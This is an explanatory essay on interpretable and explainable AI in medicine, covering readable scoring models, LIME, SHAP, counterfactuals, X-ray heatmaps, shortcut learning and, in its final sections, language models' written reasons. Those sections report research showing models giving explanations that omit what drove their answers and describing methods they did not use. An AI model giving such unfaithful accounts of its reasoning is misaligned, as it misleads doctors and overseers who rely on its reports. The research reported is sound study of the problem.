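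Even a readable model can be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 findings. It scored 0.783, level with the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 graphs. They acknowledge that experts can't examine that many carefully, and suggest showing the largest contributions for each patient instead. For one patient, the top six were all drugs, which together suggested aggressive chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues write that these six tripled the odds of a return to hospital. The printed contributions add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7, so a reader who has the numbers can correct the text. But a false pattern far down the list could easily go unnoticed, as the asthma pattern might have among 4,000 graphs.

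### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She says an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, the model would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. A readable model avoids this problem because the displayed sum is the one that produced the answer.

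Small, readable models also reduce the chance of typing errors. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the completed forms will contain a mistake (about 73% if the errors are independent). A five-item score would have a mistake on about 5% of forms. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS in data from one Florida county.

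Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a temperature or a blood test result. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

She also has a theoretical reason for expecting readable models to be about as accurate as unreadable ones. Many different models fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She admits that finding it can take a lot of computing and expert time, but thinks it is worth the effort when a flawed model could do serious harm.

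She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require makers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. That requirement seems hard to object to, since a hospital needs the figure to judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

### Images and free text

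The argument is weaker for images and free text, which opaque models handle much better. Neither comes as a list of meaningful findings. An X-ray consists of millions of pixels, and a weight for the brightness of each one would be visible but useless. In a doctor's notes, a fixed weight for the word "pneumonia" would count "his mother had pneumonia" as evidence about the patient.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images and that readability is harder to define for them. She proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training. To identify a bird, it might match the head with the head of one known sparrow and the throat with that of another, then add up the similarities. Those matches produce the answer, so the explanation is faithful within its limits, and these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones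 they were adapted from. A later paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), claims that such methods lose no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks.

Chest X-rays are very different from bird pictures, since the signs of disease can be faint and doctors disagree about them. Nobody can yet interpret how the network measures similarity, either. A radiologist could see that the program matched a shadow with one from an earlier case of pneumonia, but she might not be able to tell whether it relied on the shadow's texture or the make of the X-ray machine.

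A program can combine an opaque model with a readable one. An opaque image reader could look for a shadow on the X-ray, and a readable model could add "shadow: present" to the balance sheet with its own weight. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data already listed X-ray findings this way, such as a collapsed lung. The doctor would still have to take that line on trust, but she could ask a radiologist to check for the shadow and delete the line if there was none.

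### What readability costs in accuracy

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on a health survey of 442,067 Americans. The models had to identify people who had already had a heart attack. A readable model of Caruana's type scored an AUC of 0.843, and all ten fell between 0.8395 and 0.844. The best opaque model scored 0.001 higher than the readable one, but took more than 19 minutes to process 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the readable model.

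The choice of findings mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. Every model scored about 0.89 until the researchers removed an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often result from a heart attack. In the running case, using them would be like predicting pneumonia from a prescription for antibiotics. A user might spot such an item on a balance sheet, but with an opaque model would see only the impressive score.

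This result also supports Rudin's theory under difficult conditions, because more data should leave fewer models tied for best. Even with data from several hundred thousand people, the readable model performed essentially as well as the others.

Small medical studies are much less informative. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, which covers 78 patients operated on for bleeding around the brain, logistic regression scored 0.881 and the best opaque model 0.885. The paper warns that this isn't evidence that the two models perform equally well, because with so few patients the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. It still recommends logistic regression for routine use because that model is simpler and readable.

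Reviews that pool several studies disagree on whether machine learning predicts better than regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* found that, for stroke patients, regression models had an average score of 0.83 and machine learning models 0.81, with individual machine learning scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.98. For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found a higher score for machine learning, 0.846 compared with 0.775. The machine learning figure comes from only two studies, and the difference could be due to chance.

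Some comparisons favour opaque models. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), readable models predicted children's asthma attacks less well than neural networks. Neural networks and combinations of decision trees also rank highest in *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark for data in tables. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. These depend on how often a model beats the others, so a tiny but regular lead can look large.

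Accuracy also depends on which readable model a developer picks. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. So a developer who tries only logistic regression and finds it inaccurate hasn't shown that the task needs an opaque model. Billa and colleagues didn't test opaque models, but they regard an earlier comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), as strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate.

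For findings that fit in a table, a model that adds up the evidence in view of the user usually loses little accuracy, and sometimes none. A hospital should still measure the loss for the disease in question, since a difference of 0.07, if real, would mean missing patients whom a better model would have caught.

### A visible weight is not a cause

The balance sheet subtracts 36 points for a stuffy nose because it suggests a cold, not because it protects the lungs from pneumonia. If the patient uses a nasal spray and then truthfully answers that his nose is clear, the program raises his probability of pneumonia from 3.6% to at least 5%, though nothing in his lungs has changed.

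For diagnosis this is often harmless, since a finding can indicate a disease without causing it. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the weight to decide what to do. Patients with asthma did have a lower death rate while hospitals gave them intensive care, but a program that ended that care would also have ended their lower death rate.

Weights can change sign when the list of findings changes. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the developers added another finding closely correlated with asthma and refitted Caruana's model, asthma by itself would probably raise the risk. Similarly, in a simple model from the study of childhood asthma attacks, sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, appeared to protect children, but this effect disappeared in models that allowed for how pollutants, temperature and neighbourhood conditions act together.

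Deleting a weight doesn't always remove the pattern behind it. With one threshold for everybody, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' readable model detected 89% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75% of the women. Averaged over repeated runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other findings partly stood in for sex. The researchers had to adjust the starting points for men and women separately to reduce it to about 1 point. A hospital that deletes the asthma term from the pneumonia model may face the same difficulty, because the model still includes wheezing and chronic lung disease.

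## Explaining models whose working cannot be read

Nobody can follow the full calculation of an opaque model, such as one a hospital uses to read X-rays, so developers use methods that explain its conclusions afterwards. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, call these methods *post-hoc* because they extract an explanation from a system that already exists. Many of them work from outside the model, using a second program to feed it altered versions of a patient's data and record how the output changes.

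An invented program with two inputs is enough to compare the main methods. It displays "pneumonia" when the probability is above 50%.

| Cough | Stuffy head | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | 10% |
| no | yes | 4% |
| yes | yes | 60% |

Either finding alone makes little difference, but together they raise the probability to 60%. No doctor would accept that result, which the program may have learned from a hospital whose pneumonia ward ticked both boxes on every form. Anyone can find the fault in a program with two inputs by trying all four combinations. But Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data has 46 findings, which give about 70 trillion combinations even if each finding is only present or absent, so the user needs a summary.

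### LIME: a simple model around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME. The paper's first example is a model that predicts flu. LIME shows the doctor a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

To get these weights, LIME makes many variants of the patient by randomly removing findings, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the variants most like the real patient. LIME limits the sum to a few findings so that a person can read it.

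For the invented program, the variants are the four rows of the table. If they all count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at −7.75 and adds 30.5 points for a cough and 24.5 for a stuffy head. It gives a patient with both findings 47%, although the program's own figure is 60%, so the simple model used to explain the verdict of pneumonia wouldn't have reached that verdict. (LIME would give the patient's own row more influence and get closer to 60%, at the cost of larger errors elsewhere.)

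Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar patients, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user. That would help a lot here, because the sum is wrong by almost 13 points on every row.

They also tested LIME on models whose workings they could read. The models classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words from each review, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words. This is a good result, but a method can do well on readable models and still fail on a large neural network.

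LIME's weights also depend on how different the variants are from the patient. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. Caruana and colleagues' temperature curve, which rises steeply just above 40 °C, shows how this can happen. For a patient at 39.6 °C, variants within a few tenths of a degree would make temperature look irrelevant, while variants within two degrees would make it look dangerous. Both results are correct for the patients they cover, but the doctor sees only one weight for temperature.

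### Shapley values: dividing up the output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a diagnosis, SHAP divides the difference between the patient's probability and a starting value among the findings.

The difficulty is that a finding's contribution depends on which findings the program already has. SHAP therefore adds the findings in every possible order and averages the contributions:

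- Cough first: the cough raises the probability from 5% to 10% (+5), then the stuffy head raises it to 60% (+50).
- Stuffy head first: the stuffy head lowers it from 5% to 4% (−1), then the cough raises it to 60% (+56).

The cough's average is (5 + 56) / 2 = 30.5 points, and the stuffy head's is (50 − 1) / 2 = 24.5. The two add up to 55, exactly the difference between 5% and 60%. For n findings, the formula is:

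φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of findings that doesn't include finding i, |S| is the number of findings in it, and v is the output when the program has only those findings. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing up the output that has three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing finding contributes nothing, and a finding's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the finding adds at least as much as before, whatever the other findings are. LIME with its usual settings doesn't guarantee all three, and in the example its contributions add up to less than the output.

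But a doctor who sees "stuffy head: +24.5" will conclude that the program treats a stuffy head as evidence of pneumonia, when by itself a stuffy head lowers the probability. If the two findings acted separately, a patient with both would have a 9% probability of pneumonia: the starting 5%, plus 5 points for the other finding, minus 1 for the stuffy head. The other 51 points come from the combination, and SHAP gives half of them to each finding. The program's fault is the effect it gives the combination, and the explanation doesn't show that effect. Software could list the effects of pairs separately, as Caruana's model does, but 46 findings make 1,035 pairs.

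SHAP also needs a meaning for "the program doesn't have this finding", since most models can't accept a blank. In the example a missing finding counted as absent. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from a set of background patients and averages the outputs, and the choice of patients changes the explanation. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, and assuming independent findings, the contribution is:

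weight × (patient's value − average value in the background)

In the balance sheet for pneumonia, a fever is worth 110 points. If 20% of the background patients have a fever, SHAP gives this patient's fever 110 × (1 − 0.2) = 88 points. If 60% have one, SHAP gives it 44, even though the program and the patient are the same. A cough gets no points if all the background patients have one. The screen should therefore state who the background patients are, just as it should give the source of the prior.

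SHAP can rarely calculate exact values when there are many findings, so it normally estimates them from a sample. A common shortcut treats the findings as independent, so it mixes one patient's values with another's. SHAP then runs the model on combinations that no patient could have, such as a temperature of 41 °C and no fever.

### What a contribution of zero means

A finding with a contribution of zero can still have made a difference, although a doctor would naturally assume it had not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives examples. One is a small model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is "yes", the output is always 1. If the first input is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when the second is "no".

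When both inputs are yes, the model outputs 1, and the first input alone guarantees that output. SHAP nevertheless gives the first input a score of 0 and the second 0.25. Adding the first input before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two effects, which cancel out.

SHAP measures the average change from a typical case, and it correctly gives zero here. Létoffé and colleagues instead ask which inputs determine the output, which is closer to how most doctors would understand the explanation.

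Contributions above zero can mislead too. *Null importance* (2026) points out that an input can get credit for helping when another input is missing, even if the full model predicts just as well without it. For example, "feels hot" may add nothing when a program has the patient's exact temperature, but it still gets credit from the orders that put it before the temperature.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about SHAP and related methods, whose contributions add up to the output. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the contributions may do no better than guessing whether raising a finding slightly would raise or lower the output. This is because the contributions are measured against a background group of patients. A temperature of 39.6 °C may get a large positive contribution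 because most background patients are at 37 °C, but one can infer little from this about what the model would do at 39.8 °C.

The theorem requires a method to work for every model of that kind, which is a severe test, and it doesn't apply to simple weighted sums. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They propose instead deciding what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. A doctor who wonders whether the temperature matters can enter 36.9 °C instead of 39.6 °C and see whether the conclusion changes. For the invented program, the table of four outputs is a better explanation than the two Shapley values.

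### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the verdict

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have had to differ for the program to give another answer. Wachter and colleagues use the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant learns something useful from this explanation without needing to know anything about the model.

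To find a counterfactual, a computer leaves the model unchanged and searches for an altered input x′ that gives the desired output y′ and stays close to the original x. It minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that are far from the desired one, and the search increases λ until the output is close enough. The second term is the distance from the original. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each finding by how much that finding typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few findings.

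The invented program has two counterfactuals: "without the stuffy head, the probability would be 10%" and "without the cough, it would be 4%". The first shows a fault that the Shapley values hide, and it would make a doctor suspicious straight away, because a stuffy head shouldn't make a cough more likely to be pneumonia.

The search can also produce nonsensical values. Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but some counterfactuals changed it to 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, one counterfactual gave a student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Adjusting the distance for the typical spread of each variable made the grades sensible. A medical version needs similar limits, because otherwise its counterfactuals may include implausible values,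 such as a body temperature of 20 °C.

Even a possible change, such as "if the patient were 30 years younger", can be useless because it gives the doctor nothing to check. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals. They also warn that a variable may have affected the conclusion even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, a program whose counterfactual changes only the temperature may also be using the name of the hospital.

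X-rays are harder to explain with counterfactuals, because changes that people can barely see can flip an image model's answer. The counterfactual for an X-ray might therefore be a second X-ray that looks identical to the first but gets a different diagnosis.

### Abductive explanations: findings that are enough

An *abductive explanation* is a set of findings that guarantees the verdict whatever the values of the other findings, and that would lose this guarantee if any finding were removed. In the invented program, that set is the cough and the stuffy head together. Neither is enough alone, because the probability is then only 10% or 4%.

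The guarantee is much more informative for a program with more inputs. If a cough and a stuffy head were enough for "pneumonia", the program would display that verdict for everyone who had both, including someone with a normal temperature, clear lungs on examination and a reassuring blood test. A doctor who saw this explanation could reject the verdict immediately. If the two findings aren't enough, the explanation has to name whatever else the verdict depends on.

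For example, on the balance sheet with fever, low oxygen and crackles, those three findings are enough for a probability above 50%, whether or not the patient has a stuffy nose, assuming that absent findings add no points. Fever and crackles alone don't guarantee a probability above 50%, so the explanation would direct the doctor to the low oxygen reading, which belonged to another patient.

In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) use this method to compare programs with doctors. They define *critical symptoms* as findings that are enough by themselves for a doctor to make the diagnosis, and check whether the program can make the same diagnosis without them. If it can, it has another way to reach the diagnosis, which someone should examine.

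One of their models predicted whether people in the technology industry had sought treatment for their mental health. US citizenship was the input that mattered most often, in 158 of 553 positive cases. This may be a reasonable predictor of who seeks treatment, because access to care differs between countries. It would be a bad reason for diagnosing an illness, and with the explanation, anyone who used the model for diagnosis could see the problem.

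Sonna and Grastien's comparison with doctors is less convincing. The critical symptoms came from combinations that always had a positive label in the training data, not from doctors, and they say that such rules need careful validation. On tumour data, all three models gave the expected answer in every case the rule covered, but the most closely aligned model relied on the rule alone in about 14% of those cases. Sonna and Grastien then proposed a looser standard, which requires at least one of the program's explanations to contain the critical symptoms. That is fairer, since there may be several good reasons for a diagnosis.

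Fast methods can establish the guarantee for some kinds of model, but the calculation is hard for others. For complex models, researchers may check only a sample of patients, and the guarantee then covers only that sample. Even a complete guarantee applies only to the model's behaviour. It can prove that a cough and a stuffy head are enough for the model to reach its conclusion, even if neither is good evidence of pneumonia.

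Létoffé and colleagues combine this approach with Shapley values, giving a set of findings a value of 1 if it guarantees the verdict and 0 otherwise. They compared the five most important inputs under their method and under SHAP, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small set of flower measurements. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong given the 0.84, but the two methods did disagree badly on most of the larger datasets. They developed one of the methods, and the comparison can't show which would help a doctor more.

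### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

For images, the usual explanation is a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay on the parts of the picture said to have influenced the output. One method, LIME, divides an X-ray into patches, greys out different combinations of them, and highlights the patches that raise the software's estimated probability of pneumonia.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses the neural network's internal calculations instead. Late in its processing, the network produces coarse maps, each showing where a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each map affects the output, adds the maps together with those weights, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to cover the picture. The maps are often only 7 squares by 7. On a chest X-ray about 35 cm across, each square is about 5 cm wide, so the smooth red patch on the screen looks more precise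 than it is.

Suppose a heatmap colours the lower right lung red. It would look the same whether the network had responded to the cloudy shadow of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, a tube, or a difference in brightness that depends on the X-ray machine. A radiologist who sees a shadow there will naturally assume that the network responded to it, so a heatmap can be plausible without being faithful to how the network reached its conclusion.

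In *CHERIE*, Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues describe a prototype that displays both kinds of heatmap for chest X-rays. Participants in a 30-person workshop, about a third of them from healthcare, wanted text alongside the picture. They also wanted to see the original X-ray before the AI's diagnosis, to avoid bias. The text could help if it names what the network detected and is itself faithful. Fouad and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and LIME are widely used in medical imaging, but nobody has extensively validated them in real clinical situations.

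### Testing the heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained network and replaced what it had learned with random numbers, layer by layer. This made its answers worthless, so a heatmap that depended on what the network had learned should have changed completely. Heatmaps from some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing the outlines in the picture, which look convincing because they mark where the objects are. Grad-CAM passed the test. A heatmap that passes depends on the network but may still explain its answers poorly.

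*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) measured how well seven heatmap methods matched radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than other radiologists at the same task. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

A heatmap may match radiologists' outlines poorly because it misrepresents which parts of the image the network used, or because the network used the wrong parts. In the second case the user needs to see the mismatch, so a developer who adjusted heatmaps to resemble the outlines could make them less faithful to what the network did.

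These tests are several years old, and developers have since built image readers in other ways, so the results may not apply to newer ones. But the randomisation test takes little computation, and a maker can repeat it on any network it sells.

### When the program recognises the hospital

Some networks do base their conclusions on the wrong part of an image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The odds of pneumonia were therefore about 43 times higher for an X-ray from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH, a far larger difference than any single symptom or sign makes.

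A network could identify almost perfectly which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

To check the cause, the researchers built training sets in which one hospital had ten times as much pneumonia as the other. The network's score rose on those hospitals but not in Indiana. In effect, it had learned how common pneumonia was at each hospital and used the image to identify the hospital. A doctor can't correct for this because the screen doesn't show it.

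DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in programs that detected COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Researchers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so a network could succeed by recognising the collection. The programs seemed very accurate but were less so on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted text labels and the edges of the picture as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second network to alter an X-ray until the first classified it as positive or negative, in effect producing a counterfactual image. The labels and edges changed in these images too.

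### The critics and the developers' reply

Babic and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. The explanation comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so a doctor who follows it hasn't learned why the first model gave its answer. Rudin's case for readable models starts from the same problem, but Babic and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to London's, that regulators should focus less on explanations and more on testing whether the software is safe and effective.

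Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can give a rough idea of how a system generally works, but can't reliably justify a decision about one patient. A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the result, but not which feature in that area mattered. Users have to guess, and they tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, including tests at other hospitals.

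Zech's study partly supports them, since the test in Indiana exposed the problem. But a test at a third hospital shows only that the score falls, not that the network is reading labels. Developers defend the methods as a way to find that out.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, but only three did after the whole group saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Snow is easy to recognise, though, and a difference in brightness between two X-ray machines would be much harder to spot.

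Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number strongly predicted the diagnosis. If an explanation lists that number, users can see at once that the model is wrongly relying on it.

Developers can use unreliable explanations in a way that doctors can't. A developer can look at thousands of heatmaps, notice that many mark a label in the corner of the image, cover the label and run the network again. If the output changes, she has found a fault, even if half the other heatmaps were misleading. A doctor has one patient and one heatmap. If it marks the corner, she should distrust the network's conclusion. If it marks the lung, she has learned very little, because a network that uses the lung can also use the label.

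### Concepts and similar cases

Some researchers have tried to show what a network detected in an image as well as where. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for knee X-rays that first estimates medical features such as bone spurs, then calculates the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. If a doctor disagrees with the estimate for bone spurs, she can change it and the program recalculates the severity. A version for pneumonia might display "cloudy area in the right lung: yes; fluid around the lung: no".

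The method is weaker when the estimates are numbers such as 0.83 rather than plain yes or no, because the network can use small differences between them to pass on other information. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A pneumonia program might encode which hospital an image came from in the second decimal place of its estimate for "cloudy area". Somebody also has to label the features in thousands of training images, which is slow and expensive.

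In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed a test called TCAV for existing networks. A developer collects images that show a feature, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, and images that don't. She finds the direction in which the network's internal numbers differ between the two groups, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the probability the network assigns to the disease. The test can show that a network is sensitive to a feature, but only if someone thinks to test for it, and nobody would have tested for the hospital's label before suspecting that the network used it.

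Other programs explain a conclusion by showing similar patients. Rudin's networks do this as part of the calculation, but a developer can also add this kind of explanation to an opaque model by finding the earlier cases that the model represents most similarly. Combi and colleagues describe a system that used an opaque model to predict whether breast cancer would return, and explained the prediction by finding comparable cases. In a questionnaire, 32 oncologists rated the system favourably, although the model had made its prediction without using those cases.

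Showing the doctor similar patients gives her something she can check. If the program retrieves ten X-rays and later tests confirmed pneumonia in only four of those patients, she has reason to doubt a confident diagnosis of pneumonia. The model may still have matched the X-rays for a bad reason, such as that they were taken on the same type of machine. Displaying the hospital beside each X-ray would help. If all the matches with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and all those without it from the NIH, the doctor could see the pattern without knowing anything about neural networks.

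## Written reasons from language models

A doctor looking at a heatmap or a row of similar X-rays has to work out for herself what the program detected. A chatbot explains its diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read. But like a heatmap, its explanation can be plausible without reflecting how it reached the diagnosis.

### How the diagnosis and its reasons come about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Rejeleene and Mehta (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, illustrate this with a sentence that could continue with "bronchitis", "pulmonary embolism" or "pneumonia", each with its own probability. Whichever the model picks becomes the diagnosis, and the model writes its reasons in the same way.

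A language model generates each word or part of a word from the text before it, so it matters whether the diagnosis or the reasons come first. If the model writes "pneumonia" before its reasons, those reasons can't have contributed to the diagnosis. If it writes the reasons first, they can affect the diagnosis, and a false statement among them can change it. Developers often have models write out their reasoning first, a technique called *chain of thought*, because this tends to improve the answers. Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before the answer that the user sees. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace, so a user who reads "Pneumonia, because..." can't tell whether the model wrote those reasons before it reached the diagnosis.

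Even reasons that a model writes before its answer may have little to do with that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model does many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation describes a single series of steps. It cites researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers close to those two. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. This explanation didn't accurately describe what the model had done, but anyone can check that the school method gives 95.

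### Two replies about the same cough

Here are two invented replies to the user with a cough and a stuffy head:

> This is most likely a cold. A stuffy nose makes pneumonia less likely, and you haven't mentioned breathlessness or chest pain. You haven't given your temperature, so it would help to take it. A high temperature or shortness of breath would be a reason to see a doctor.

> Your symptoms point to pneumonia. A cough with a fever suggests that an infection has reached the lungs, and your congestion is consistent with this. Please see a doctor today for a chest X-ray.

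Both replies are fluent, but the user never mentioned a fever. He can catch the invented fever by comparing each finding in the reply with what he typed. He can then take his temperature and ask again, adding that it is 36.9 °C. If the new reply no longer suggests pneumonia, the invented fever probably contributed to the earlier suggestion. If it still suggests pneumonia, but now because of "the persistent cough", he has good reason to distrust it.

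He would probably miss two other faults in the second reply. Even a real fever would raise his probability of pneumonia only from 3.6% to about 10%, and his congestion, which the reply presents as fitting pneumonia, is evidence against it.

Rejeleene and Mehta describe a related error. If a doctor types that a patient "has a cough, but denies fever or shortness of breath", a model may respond to the words typical of pneumonia and not properly account for "denies". They don't measure how often this happens. They advise doctors to ask the same question in two different ways and check whether the reasoning stays consistent.

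*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, rewording each question three times. The most consistent model gave its original answer to 90% of the reworded questions, and the least consistent to 49%. Asking a question again in different words can therefore expose an unreliable answer, but a model can also give the same wrong answer both times.

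### Removing a finding

Researchers test faithfulness on a larger scale in much the same way. They remove or change a finding that the model gave as a reason and see whether the answer changes.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list up to five reasons for its answer and support each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept that the model had cited changed the answer in 23% of cases, and in 19% when the concept was a symptom.

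These figures look worse than they are. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, crackles, a high C-reactive protein level and a shadow on the X-ray would keep her diagnosis if someone crossed out the fever, even though it had contributed to her conclusion. Similarly, removing one finding might lower a model's probability for pneumonia without changing its answer, and a test that records only the answer would miss that effect.

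Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%). They suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one has little effect. On hard questions, a model may change its answer even when the question stays the same.

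Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, checked the reasons as well as the answer. They edited exam questions, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and recorded whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new information. For 11 models that anyone can download, the results were roughly as follows:

| Reasoning mentions the change | Answer changes | Share of cases | What it suggests |
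|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3% | The finding probably mattered |
| Yes | No | 8% | Other findings may have outweighed it |
| No | Yes | 17% | The reasoning left out something that mattered |
| No | No | 73% | The model may have ignored the change |

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The reasoning rarely mentioned the edit, which is more worrying. When the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model kept discussing the acute form. However, a model can take a change into account without mentioning it, and most of the 11 models were small.

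Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning itself, for instance by deleting a step, and had the model continue from there. This hardly affected accuracy. But the model still had the question, so it could have worked out the answer again.

### Planting a hint

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain what led a model to its answer, but researchers can supply a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is very probably responsible, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

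*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, showed that a model's written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave reasons for the chosen option but did not mention the pattern.

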